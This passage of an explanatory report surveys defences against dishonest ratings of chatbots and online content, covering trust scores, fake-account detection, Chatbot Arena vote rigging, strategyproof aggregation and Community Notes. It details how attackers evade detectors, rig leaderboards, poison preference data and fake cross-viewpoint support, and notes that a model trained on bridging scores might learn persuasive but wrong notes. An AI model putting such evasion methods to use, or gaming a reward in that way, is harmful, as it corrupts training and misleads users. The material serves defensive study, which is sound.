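For a vote that the model finds unlikely (p = 0.2), w is 0.69 if the user's reliability is 0.9 and 0.2 if their reliability is 0.5. The method then updates the user's reliability to the average w of their votes. Cao and colleagues report gains of up to 7 percentage points on a standard chatbot benchmark. They also prove that the method finds each user's true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model already predicts true preferences perfectly. In practice the model learns partly from the suspect votes, so users could mislead it much as gaslight trolls misled the filters.

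These methods are hard to apply to ordinary user feedback because it is usually binary and sparse. *REALM* (2026), which estimates annotators' expertise without any checked answers, ranked annotators correctly in all 15 of its tests. But on a dataset with only two possible answers, it estimated one annotator's expertise at 0.28 when the true value was 0.9. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, which applies the Dawid–Skene method to preference data, the 227 annotators of one dataset had an average reliability of 0.646. Most of those who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few examples. Chatbot users typically rate far less than paid annotators, so a low score would often just mean that a user was new.

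### Facebook's trust score

A company can check some answers itself instead of relying on the majority. In 2018 Facebook confirmed that it was doing this with users' reports of false news. It scored users' trustworthiness from zero to one, according to *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the South China Morning Post.

Gizmodo's *Facebook Pushes Back on Reporting About its User Trust Ranking* includes an example from Tessa Lyons, the product manager in charge of fighting misinformation, of how Facebook weighed users' reports. If a user reported an article as false and a fact-checker confirmed it, Facebook might give that user's later reports more weight. It would give less weight to reports from someone who reported articles indiscriminately, including ones that fact-checkers found to be true. Reports from many trusted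 users could move a post up the fact-checkers' queue, but a spokesperson said the score did little else.

*Facebook flags users who try to 'game' fact-checking effort* (2018) reports that Facebook rejected the term "reputation score" and insisted that it had no single rating of its users. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook has a trustworthiness score for you, but it's top secret* (2018) criticised the secrecy of the criteria and asked whether the score would affect how widely Facebook showed a user's own posts. Keeping the criteria secret makes the score harder to game, but it also leaves users unable to correct mistakes in their scores.

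The fact-checkers' verdicts don't depend on what other users report, so this kind of score can work even if most reports are dishonest. It also works when no two users report the same article, but it needs enough checked reports per person, because someone who guesses at random has a one in eight chance of being right three times in a row. A patient troll could also earn a high score with accurate reports and then use it to back a false report on a chosen target.

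Lyons said that people often reported a story as false because they disagreed with its premise or wanted to harm a publisher. The score would mark down both groups. That is defensible when users are judging whether an article is false, but much harder to justify when they are judging whether a chatbot's answer was too long. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that expert checks are a poor test of preference annotators because two careful people can legitimately prefer different replies. They propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves. This should catch people who click at random, but a troll could easily pass by answering consistently.

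### What a small trusted sample can recover

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that a manager can find good items even when most raters are dishonest. A share α of the raters is reliable, and the others can do anything, including collude. The manager wants to select the best items, a share β of the total, and personally rates a few at random. With 99% probability, the average quality of the selection is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the numbers of ratings are at least of this order:

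- Each rater: 1 / (βα³ε⁴)
- The manager: log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

With as many items as raters, neither number grows as the crowd gets larger. Reliable raters broadly agree, so their ratings form one large cluster. At most 1/α separate clusters of that size can exist, and the manager can compare each with the manager's own ratings and choose the best match. Without those ratings, the manager would face a more general form of the swap problem, in which a dishonest majority could copy the reliable raters' pattern with the items shuffled and nobody could tell the copy from the original.

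The proof assumes that reliable raters make independent errors, that they rank items in roughly the same order as the manager does, and that the manager assigns items to raters at random. Chatbot users choose what to rate, and an honest user whose rankings differ widely from the manager's would count as unreliable. If half the raters are reliable and the manager wants the best half of the items to within 0.1, then, ignoring constant factors, the manager must provide about 740 ratings, which is feasible, but each rater must provide about 160,000. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number per rater could probably be lower, but it would have to be far lower to suit people who rate only a handful of replies.

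Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, extend the idea from choosing items to estimating quantities and training models. They assume that a share α of the data is genuine and assume nothing about the rest. When α is half or less, no method can guarantee the right answer, but a method may be able to return a short list that contains a good one. Choosing from a list of m candidates takes only about log m checked data points, which must come from the same source as the genuine data.

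For estimating an average, the list has on the order of 1/α candidates, and at least one is within roughly σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the truth, where σ limits how widely the genuine data vary in any one direction. If 10% of the data is genuine, the list has about ten candidates and the best has an error of about 5.5σ, again ignoring constant factors. That error would be large if each data point were a single measurement. But with 1,000 measurements per data point, a typical genuine point is about 32σ from the average, so the best candidate is much more accurate than a genuine point picked at random.

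The method works because planted data can't move the estimate far if they resemble the genuine data, and they form a separate cluster if they differ a lot. Sincere users with different tastes would also form clusters, and the checked points would favour the group most like the people who did the checking.

These guarantees cover convex problems, in which training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Training a neural reward model is not one of them. Even for a simple linear classifier, which sorts data points into two classes, Charikar and colleagues call their general bound "essentially vacuous", because a classifier that gave every point a 50% chance of either class would also satisfy it. Telling good replies from bad ones is much more like classification than like estimating an average, so the theorem offers a reward model little protection.

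## Detecting fake accounts and organised voting

Trust scores are based on each user's own record, so a group can get past them using new accounts, accounts that rate honestly until the group needs them, or accounts hijacked from real people.

In one sample of groups producing false likes on Facebook, more used hijacked accounts than fake ones. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Facebook used to find groups of accounts inflating the number of likes on its pages. Investigators examined 22 of these groups, picked at random, and concluded that all had gained their likes by deception. Only five used fake accounts. Another 13 used malicious browser extensions, and the other four involved other malware, stolen passwords or tricking the account's owner. In the 17 groups that used hijacked accounts, a false like could have come from an account with years of honest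 use.

Such accounts look normal one at a time, so a developer has to compare them with one another.

### Signs that accounts are working together

Accounts in a campaign often act at the same time. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, compared 450 accounts that Facebook had caught posting diet-pill adverts with 450 ordinary ones. Over a week, the advertisers uploaded photos from a few internet addresses and kept switching among them. Ordinary users' uploads were much more spread out in time and came from many more addresses. The researchers suggest that attackers act together partly to save money, because they pay for computers by the hour and their customers set deadlines. Unpaid volunteers have neither reason, but a post asking for votes could still bring them all at once. A news story or a faulty update could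 also bring many honest users at once.

Matching ratings on the same targets are a stronger sign of coordination when the combination is unusual. Two people who vote down the same bad recipe probably just dislike it, but their agreement is hard to explain by chance if it extends to ten obscure questions within the hour. This sign is harder to use with chatbots than on Facebook, where many accounts can like the same page. Chatbot users mostly rate replies that nobody else has seen, so a developer would first have to group replies by topic or some other feature. If the groups are too broad, thousands of strangers will match by accident.

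Account age is easy to check, but treating new accounts as suspicious would also flag honest new users, and attackers can buy older accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) counted 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces, with a total value of over $64 million, or about $1,700 each on average. Accounts with large audiences presumably raise that average, and a campaign that only needs votes can use accounts without them.

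Shared devices and internet addresses can also link accounts, but many honest people share an address through a public network or an internet provider. Cao and colleagues found that a few addresses each served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day. The roughly two million malicious accounts their system caught in a month used about 1.2 million addresses, fewer than two accounts per address. Browser cookies can narrow the search to particular machines.

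### How SynchroTrap finds a group

SynchroTrap, the system that Cao and colleagues built at Facebook, combines several of these signs:

1. It records each action with the account, the time, and either the target (such as a page) or the internet address it came from.
2. It counts actions by two accounts as a match if they share a target or address and happened within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
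3. It calculates how similar each pair of accounts was over a longer period, such as a week.
4. It links every pair whose similarity is above a threshold.
5. It puts all accounts that are connected by links, directly or through other accounts, into one group.
6. It discards small groups. Facebook set the limit at 200 accounts because its security team had found that nearly all members of larger groups were malicious.

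The similarity of accounts A and B is:

similarity = matches / (actions by A + actions by B − matches)

Suppose account A rates 10 replies in a week, account B rates 12, and eight of the ratings match. Their similarity is 8/14, or 0.57. With only one match, it would be 1/21, or 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 would link the accounts only in the first case. Facebook kept its real thresholds secret.

If account A is linked to B and B to C, all three join the same group even if A and C have nothing in common. An honest user could therefore end up in a group through one accidental resemblance. To limit the harm, Facebook cancelled only actions that matched something done by all the other accounts in the group.

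Facebook used SynchroTrap on logins, photo uploads, app installations, page likes and Instagram follows. In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Security staff checked random samples and found that at least 99% of the accounts in each category were malicious. Facebook's existing detection methods for page likes, Instagram follows and logins had missed at least three-quarters of the accounts SynchroTrap caught in those categories. These results don't show how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed.

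Sparse ratings would make the method less reliable for chatbots. If two users each give one thumbs-down in a week and the ratings happen to match, their similarity is 1/(1 + 1 − 1), or 1, the highest possible score. A developer could ignore accounts with very few ratings, but a campaign could then avoid detection by voting once from each account.

### Staying below the limits

An attacker can avoid SynchroTrap by spreading votes over more time, more addresses or more targets. Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap still limits the damage, even if the attacker has unlimited accounts. They divide the detection period into w time windows and prove that fewer than C(w, w/2) accounts can act on one target, or from one address, undetected. C(w, w/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the windows, rounding down.

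The limit is 35 accounts with seven one-day windows, but it rises to about 2 × 10⁴⁹ with 168 one-hour windows, which is too high to have any practical effect. The true maximum may be far lower, but calculating it is an unsolved mathematical problem.

CopyCatch has a simpler rule. It looks for at least n accounts that have all liked the same m pages, with the likes on each page falling within a set period. Beutel and colleagues give an example with limits of 20 accounts, five pages and one week. If an attacker with N accounts and M pages adds likes to one page after another as fast as the rule allows, the number of likes they can add at once is:

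(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1)

With 1,000 accounts and 100 pages, the attacker can add 4,000 + 1,900 − 76 = 5,824 likes this way, out of a possible 100,000. After that, the attacker can add fewer than 20 likes per page per week. A cleverer schedule might allow more, but how many more is also an unsolved problem.

This works well against people who sell likes, because they have to use the same accounts for many customers. It is much weaker against a group with a single goal. Under the same limits, all 1,000 accounts could like the same four pages on the same day without breaking the rule. The 200 planted votes on salt cod would also pass if each came from a different account. Reducing m to 1 would catch them, but the rule would then flag any 20 people who rated the same thing in the same week.

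Small groups are difficult to find even when they break the rule. When Beutel and colleagues planted attacks in artificial data, a single run of CopyCatch had trouble finding those that only just reached the limits, though it caught nearly all the accounts in larger ones. This is a serious weakness for chatbots, since Hillel and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with only 200 planted examples. *TrollMagnifier*, a study of state-sponsored trolls on Reddit, also describes these human-run accounts as harder to detect than traditional automated abuse.

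### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

The best measurements of organised voting on chatbots come from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on replies to their own prompts and models are ranked by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to those votes. False votes could also affect training, because LMArena offers vote data, under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, to developers who want to improve their models.

Two research teams simulated attacks on copies of the leaderboard, using about 1.7 million past votes. Attackers can often tell which model wrote an anonymous reply, and both teams relied on this. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) recognised most of the models they tested with over 95% accuracy. Their simulated attackers voted only when they thought they had spotted the target model, so they had to submit many more prompts than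 votes.

| Change in rank | Votes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Low-ranked models were easier to move, partly because they had fewer votes. Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two of their results for the top five are higher, at 1,236 and 3,125 votes.

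*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) needed fewer prompts because its attackers also used votes on unrelated models, which can change the target's rank indirectly. It reports that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's ranking. With 20,000 rigged votes, about 1% of the total, target models rose roughly ten places, compared with four when attackers voted only on the target. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by at most about one place.

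Those attackers always knew which models they were voting on. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where they had to guess, the average gain was three to five places.

Rankings are easy to change partly because the leading models have similar scores. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing less than 0.3% of the ratings was enough to change the top model on most platforms. Two models can swap places after a tiny change in score, but a reward model's scores usually have to change more before a chatbot behaves differently, so the number of votes needed to change a leaderboard probably makes attacks on training look easier than they are.

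### Raising the cost of an attack

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as:

cost = (accounts × price per account) + (actions × cost per action) + cost of learning to recognise the model

Without any defences, an attacker needs only one account, and each action costs almost nothing. The total cost is then about $440, nearly all of it for recognising the model.

Limits on each account force the attacker to get more accounts or wait longer. If each account can submit 50 prompts a day, an attacker with 100 accounts would take about six weeks to submit the 206,000 prompts needed to move a model from fifth place to first. Requiring a login makes each account harder to get, although some honest people may vote differently once they are no longer anonymous. With a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop bots, every action takes more effort.

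A site could also ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before. Huang and colleagues estimate that preparing a new prompt, and learning to recognise the target's reply to it, would cost an attacker about $2.20. Moving a model from fifth to first would then cost about $6,900 more if only the prompts that led to votes had to be new, and about $450,000 more if every prompt did. This rule would be much less of an obstacle for the company that made the model, which can recognise its own model's replies more easily and has the most to gain from a higher rank.

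### Looking for unusual voters

Huang and colleagues also tested a way to identify dishonest voters. They calculated how likely an average voter would be to make all of a user's choices, and did the same for simulated honest voters. They flagged a user whose choices were less likely than those of about 99% of the simulated voters. By design, this flags about 1% of honest voters even if everyone has the same tastes. Honest voters with unusual tastes would presumably be flagged more often than other honest voters.

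The test caught attackers who voted at random in comparisons that did not include the target, but attackers who followed the public ranking in those comparisons easily avoided it. To catch them, the researchers tried publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copied them would vote differently from honest users. Larger alterations exposed more attackers but made the public ranking less accurate.

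Min and colleagues ran the original test on their own attackers. When the attackers cast ordinary votes about a fifth of the time, the detection rate fell to 20%, and they lost less than 15% of their gain in rank. Suspending accounts that cast 100 identical votes in a row removed 80% of the gain from attackers who skipped every comparison that didn't include the target. Attackers could avoid this rule by voting at random instead of skipping.

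Because attackers can use many accounts, Min and colleagues also tried a filter that judged each vote separately, regardless of who cast it. The strictest version discarded a vote whenever past results gave the losing model more than a 70% chance of winning. Attackers who used every comparison could still raise their chosen model six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the mildest version. The filter would also distort honest results. If the better model wins 75% of the time, discarding every vote for its opponent makes it appear to win every time.

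### What the leaderboard's operator has changed

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users before Huang and colleagues began working with its developers. It then started adding more defences, including CAPTCHA checks and logins. The operator said in a note in the researchers' paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only mildly reassuring, because the best-disguised attackers in the simulations would probably have gone unnoticed.

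LMArena, as the operator later called itself, promised to publish all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July 2025. The published data let outsiders recalculate the ranking, but the policy mentions only votes and model identities. Unless the data also showed which votes came from the same person, nobody outside the company could look for coordinated accounts. Publishing votes also helps attackers somewhat. In Min and colleagues' realistic test, attackers who had the past votes gained five places on average, compared with three for those who had only the public scores.

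The site is now called Arena. From late April to October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) recorded no discovery or removal of fake votes, but it did record corrections for bias among ordinary voters. In May, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena adjusted its scores for both biases. It could do this because each bias had a known direction across many voters, unlike the bias from a hidden campaign.

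In June, Arena launched a separate ranking for AI agents that also uses users' behaviour, such as whether they download the files an agent produces. Faking this behaviour is possible but probably takes more work than clicking a vote. Arena also now shows the range of ranks each model could have, given the statistical uncertainty in the scores. This should stop readers from taking small differences too seriously, but it doesn't prevent rigging, because the calculation treats planted votes as additional evidence, which may even narrow the range.

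### Discounting a whole burst

Steam, Valve's online game store, uses a cruder method that doesn't depend on finding fake accounts. Players sometimes "review bomb" a game, posting large numbers of negative reviews at once to punish its developer. Since 2019, Valve's software has alerted staff to unusual surges in reviews. If the staff decide that a surge isn't about the game, Valve leaves every review from that period out of the game's default score, whoever wrote it. The reviews stay on the site, and users can choose to include them in the scores they see.

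Excluding reviews posted during a surge from the score can stop a campaign of real people with a single target, which SynchroTrap and CopyCatch could easily miss. But it also excludes any sincere reviews posted during the surge.

A chatbot developer could similarly set aside all the ratings on one topic from a suspicious week. That would remove the salt cod votes and any honest ones from the same week. It could also exclude a sincere campaign such as #Keep4o, in which users asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available. Such a rule would be riskiest just after a faulty update, when many honest users are likely to complain at once.

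## Rules for combining ratings that resist gaming

A developer can combine all the ratings by a rule under which users gain little by lying, instead of trying to find and remove the dishonest ones. This works best against strategic users, who lie only when they benefit from it. A troll who lies for fun won't stop, but some of these rules also limit how much damage one troll can do.

### Means and medians

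Suppose five users want replies of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, and the developer uses the average of the lengths they report. If everyone is honest, the average is 300. The user who wants 500 can move the average to 500 by reporting 1,500. The others have similar reasons to exaggerate, so the reports may soon have little to do with what anyone wants.

If the developer uses the median (the middle report), the result stays at 300 whether the last user reports 500 or 1,500. A report below 300 would only pull the median further from what that user wants. Every user therefore does best by reporting honestly, provided that each has one favourite length and likes others less the further they are from it. Hervé Moulin published the classic analysis of such rules in 1980.

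The median doesn't protect against fake accounts. If the last user opens four more accounts that also report 500, the median becomes 500. The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. If three users want 100 words and two want 500, the median is 100, even if the three would hardly notice a longer reply and the two find a short one useless.

### False votes under the Bradley–Terry formula

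Chatbot users usually vote instead of giving a numerical rating, and they can't exaggerate a single vote. But they can vote against their real preference, and they sometimes benefit from doing so when the votes are combined using the Bradley–Terry formula.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when voters have different preferences, standard training combines their votes the same way as the Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. The count orders candidates by their average share of the vote against each rival.

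The formula gives the same order because training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If every pair of replies has the same number of votes, the reply with the higher average win rate must get the higher score. When some pairs have more votes than others, the two orders match less closely.

Suppose five users vote on every pairing of three recipes, A, B and C. Three prefer A to B and B to C, while the other two prefer B to A and A to C. If those two falsely vote for C over A, the average win rates change as follows.

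| Recipe | Honest votes | With two false votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

Recipe B now ranks first, although A still beats B by three votes to two. In the fitted scores, A was 0.4 ahead of B and is now 0.3 behind. The two users caused this without changing their votes between A and B.

To do the same to a chatbot, a user would need to know which reply was the main rival and be shown a comparison that included it. Most users see two new replies and don't know what else the reward model will compare them with. A group trying to promote a general feature, such as shorter answers, would find it easier because it could vote against rival features wherever they appeared.

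Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single one. In their experiments, this revealed disagreements hidden in the data and made a chatbot less vulnerable to jailbreaks. They present the method only as a step towards solving the problem.

### Gaming a leaderboard with honest votes

Leaderboards are much easier to game in this way, because voters compare the same few models again and again. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested several strategies on more than 100,000 past LMArena votes covering 55 models. The attackers could add up to 10,000 votes, about 10% of the total, or ten copies of an existing model.

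| Strategy | What the attacker does | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated voting | Works out which vote helps the target model most | 20 places |
| Simple voting | Votes for the target, or for the weaker model if the target is absent | 15 places |
| Nomination | Enters copies of a model that loses to the target but beats its rivals | 15 places |
| Prompting | Asks questions that suit the target | 15 places |
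| Nomination and prompting | Does both | 45 places |

The 45-place gain is exceptional. Only nine models rose more than ten places under the combined strategy, compared with 23 under calculated voting alone. Gains of two or three places required far fewer votes than the largest gains, less than 2% of the votes. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, so the largest gains on LMArena's main text ranking, which has over five million votes, might take about 500,000.

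Prompting is the hardest of these strategies to filter out, because every vote can be sincere. Attackers can pick the better answer each time, and no test of honesty would catch them. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the attacker added comparisons in Hungarian, in which it did well, and another rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that in training, too, people who understand how a developer combines votes can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to supply.

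Fleisig and colleagues propose a different defence for each strategy. They suggest countering nomination by counting wins by strong models more heavily. This copies a version of the Borda count in which a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Nauru elects its parliament this way, and Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count for some elections. Researchers found strategic voting in both countries, but it seemed far less effective in Nauru.

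With the best mixture of ordinary and reduced weights, the largest gain from nomination on the leaderboard fell from 15 places to eight, but the average model's best gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The full reduction in weights did worse than the mixture, with a largest gain of 12 places and an average of 4.39. Fleisig and colleagues didn't test the new weights against false votes.

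To counter manipulation through the choice of prompts, they suggest sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight. Many Hungarian votes would then count no more in total than a few. But each vote in a small group would also carry more weight, so an attacker could do more with a few false votes in a rarely used language. The developer would also have to guess the right groups. When Fleisig and colleagues chose prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics instead of language, models still rose by up to 14 places.

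To counter false votes, they mostly suggest account checks like those Chatbot Arena has started to adopt. They also suggest limiting how many comparisons people can view without voting, so that attackers can't easily save their votes for the target model.

### Training that gives no reason to lie

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether preference tuning can have this property.

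Existing methods for combining ratings don't resist gaming. Suppose one user cares only about brevity and another only about sources. Reply A scores 0.5 on both, and reply B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. Training that maximises total satisfaction should favour A, with a total of 1, over B, with 0.75. But if the first user pretends to dislike sources as much as the second user likes them, their opinions on sources cancel out. Training then favours B, which gives the first user 0.75 instead of 0.5 and the second user nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one dishonest annotator makes the result almost as bad as possible.

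They then prove that a strategyproof method with k annotators can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. With three or more possible outcomes, a rule that never rewards lying must let one fixed voter decide, limit the choice to two fixed options, or choose at random between rules of these kinds. If one voter decides for 100 people and picks a reply that is worthless to the other 99, when another reply would have pleased all 100 almost as much as this one pleases the voter, the group gets about a hundredth of the satisfaction it could have had.

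This is a worst case over every possible set of preferences. The median avoided it in the word-count example because users' preferences had a simple shape. Kleine Buening and colleagues make similar assumptions for chatbots and then apply a median:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each annotator's votes, showing how much that person values each feature of a reply.
2. Allow a margin of error around each set of weights.
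3. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights. Repeat this for every combination of weights within the margins.
4. Choose the chatbot behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The method requires satisfaction to be a weighted sum of known features, and each annotator to judge a fixed set of pairs. The chatbot must also be able to raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. This is often unrealistic. For example, a reply with more sources is usually longer.

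Under these assumptions, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs each annotator judges. The gain doesn't reach zero because errors in the estimated weights can still make a lie worthwhile. This maximum is larger if the pairs cover the chatbot's possible behaviour poorly.

Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the loss in average satisfaction is at most about:

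√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

With ten features and 100 annotators, the first term is about 0.3. Each annotator would have to judge ten million pairs to bring the second term down to 0.1. These terms give only an upper limit on the loss, so the true loss could be far smaller, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments that would show whether it is.

The first term also depends on the median approaching the average as more annotators join, which doesn't happen when preferences are lopsided. If 60% of annotators slightly dislike a feature (a weight of −1) and 40% like it a lot (+3), the average is +0.6, but the median stays at −1 however many annotators join. As in the word-count example, the method doesn't account for how strongly the minority feels.

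The guarantee covers only one person lying alone, so a large enough group of fake accounts could still move the median. The method might suit a panel of paid annotators, but most chatbot users rate responses far too rarely for it.

### Making raters earn influence

A developer can also give new accounts very little influence and let them earn more by giving useful ratings. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) describes one such rule, the influence limiter, which they had introduced in 2007 for sites that recommend books or films.

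The limiter processes ratings in the order they arrive. Each rating changes the site's prediction of how much a target user will like an item. When the target user later rates the item, each earlier rater gains credit if their rating made the prediction more accurate and loses credit if it made the prediction less accurate.

Before each new rating, the limiter reduces the rater's influence so that the most harm it could do is no greater than:

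credit earned so far + c/n

Here n is the number of fake accounts the site's operators want to withstand, and c is the total damage they will accept. Each account can do at most c/n of net damage, so n accounts together can do at most c. This holds even if most raters are dishonest. It also removes the advantage of a patient troll, who could earn a high score on Facebook's system and then exploit it. Under the limiter, the troll's later harm can exceed the earlier help by at most c/n.

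But the limit applies to the total over all items. A group could earn credit with thousands of good ratings on train times, then use it all on misleading ratings about salt cod. Anyone who asked about salt cod would get a bad answer, even though the site would be better off overall, or at worst slightly worse off. The guarantee also counts only the immediate effect of a rating, so it doesn't cover ratings designed to mislead the predictions made after later ratings come in.

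This protection has a drawback for honest newcomers, because the limiter ignores much of the information in their ratings until they have built a record of good ones. Suppose c is 1, each good rating raises a user's limit by 10%, and a limit of 0.1 gives the user full influence. If the site wants to withstand 1,000 fake accounts, it must start each user at 0.001, and an honest user needs about 48 good ratings to reach full influence. To withstand a million, it must start each user at 0.000001, and an honest user needs about 121.

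Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), which is why multiplying the number of fake accounts by a thousand less than triples the wait in this example. They also proved that no other method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. An informed rater and a random guesser look much alike until they have rated many items, so any rule that limits the guesser must also limit the informed rater. If attackers can create unlimited accounts, a system that withstands them has to discard everything honest raters contribute.

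A chatbot developer would need a substitute for the target user's later rating, such as a sample of answers checked by staff. Even then, most users rate too rarely to ever earn much influence, so the developer would rely mainly on its most active raters.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a related guarantee that protects every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes. The reputation system helps users decide whom to deal with, so different groups can make different choices. A developer training one chatbot for everybody still has to combine the groups' preferences.

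### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Bridging gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note widely only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. A few dozen ratings from both political sides may therefore do more to get a note shown than ten thousand from one side.

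Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a study by researchers at Stanford and X, set out the core formula. A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the model predicts it as:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the average rating across the whole system.
- i_u measures how generous the user is.
- f_u is the user's position on a scale of viewpoints, and f_n is the note's. The model learns both from the ratings, and the scale usually turns out to be political.
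- i_n is the support for the note that viewpoints don't explain. X shows the note if this score is above about 0.40.

The fitting procedure chooses the values that best predict past ratings, with a penalty on large values. For a single note, this amounts to plotting each rating against the rater's position and drawing the best-fitting straight line through the points. The note's score depends on the height of the line at position zero, halfway between the two sides.

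Suppose μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for everyone, and ignore the penalties. If all raters call a note helpful, the line is flat at 1 and the score is 0.7, so X shows the note. Now suppose 90 raters at position +0.5 call it helpful and ten at −0.5 call it unhelpful. The line passes through 0.5 at the centre, so the score is 0.2 and X doesn't show the note, even though 90% of raters called it helpful. Another 900 helpful votes from raters at +0.5 would not change the score.

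The rule is strict in practice. By January 2025, volunteers had given 127 million ratings, about 60% of them "helpful", but only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes had helpful status. Another 88% needed more ratings. Selvam and colleagues cite studies in which notes reduced the spread of misinformation and increased trust in fact-checking, so the notes that appear seem useful.

The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that a study by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found no Community Note on 93.1% of false claims about the US midterms. Slow or divided raters would have the same effect, so this doesn't show that anyone gamed the system. But a group that wants to keep a note hidden needs only to prevent raters from agreeing, which is easier than getting them to agree.

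Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* with more than 15,000 simulated datasets. The algorithm hid a substantial share of helpful notes, and coordinated raters could hide all the helpful notes they targeted while hardly affecting the rest. The simulations followed the formula's assumption that one number captures each rater's viewpoint, so Truong and colleagues regard them as a basic test that the algorithm should have passed.

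### Faking disagreement

Attackers can also make a bad note look as if both sides support it. The formula infers users' viewpoints from their past ratings, so a group can have some of its accounts rate old notes as a left-wing user would and others as a right-wing user would. All of the accounts then rate the target note as helpful.

Selvam and colleagues simulated the preparation with 100 accounts that rated 100 notes each. The accounts ended up between −0.4 and +0.4 on the viewpoint scale. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings recent notes would need to rise above the threshold. Among notes with below-median scores, 7.0% needed fewer than ten ratings from accounts in that viewpoint range. The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes that attackers can reach more extreme positions than the simulated accounts did. No note with a score below −0.05 was this easy to promote.

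The estimated cost of the attack is about $30.50 per note, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month. The estimate covers only the core formula, and X has other defences. It looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. The four-rating requirement does little against this attack, which already supplies support from both sides.

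Another flaw in the formula is that a hostile rating can increase a note's score. If all of the note's raters are at −0.5 and call it helpful, a "not helpful" rating from an account at −1 makes the line steeper and raises its height at zero, and therefore the score.

X has since added a defence that recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from volunteers, and holds the note back if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. An attacker can't choose which notes X will ask about. If X asked a random 1% of users, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. A chatbot developer could similarly compare unsolicited votes with votes it requests at random, without deciding who is honest.

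### Training models on bridging scores

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using bridging to train language models to write notes. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft. The system would calculate the draft's expected bridging score from these predictions and use it as the reward.

They warn that a model trained only to maximise this score would probably produce bland notes that offend nobody. It might also learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, because raters on both sides can share a mistake. They suggest rewarding new approaches as well as high scores, which might reduce the blandness but wouldn't make the notes more accurate.

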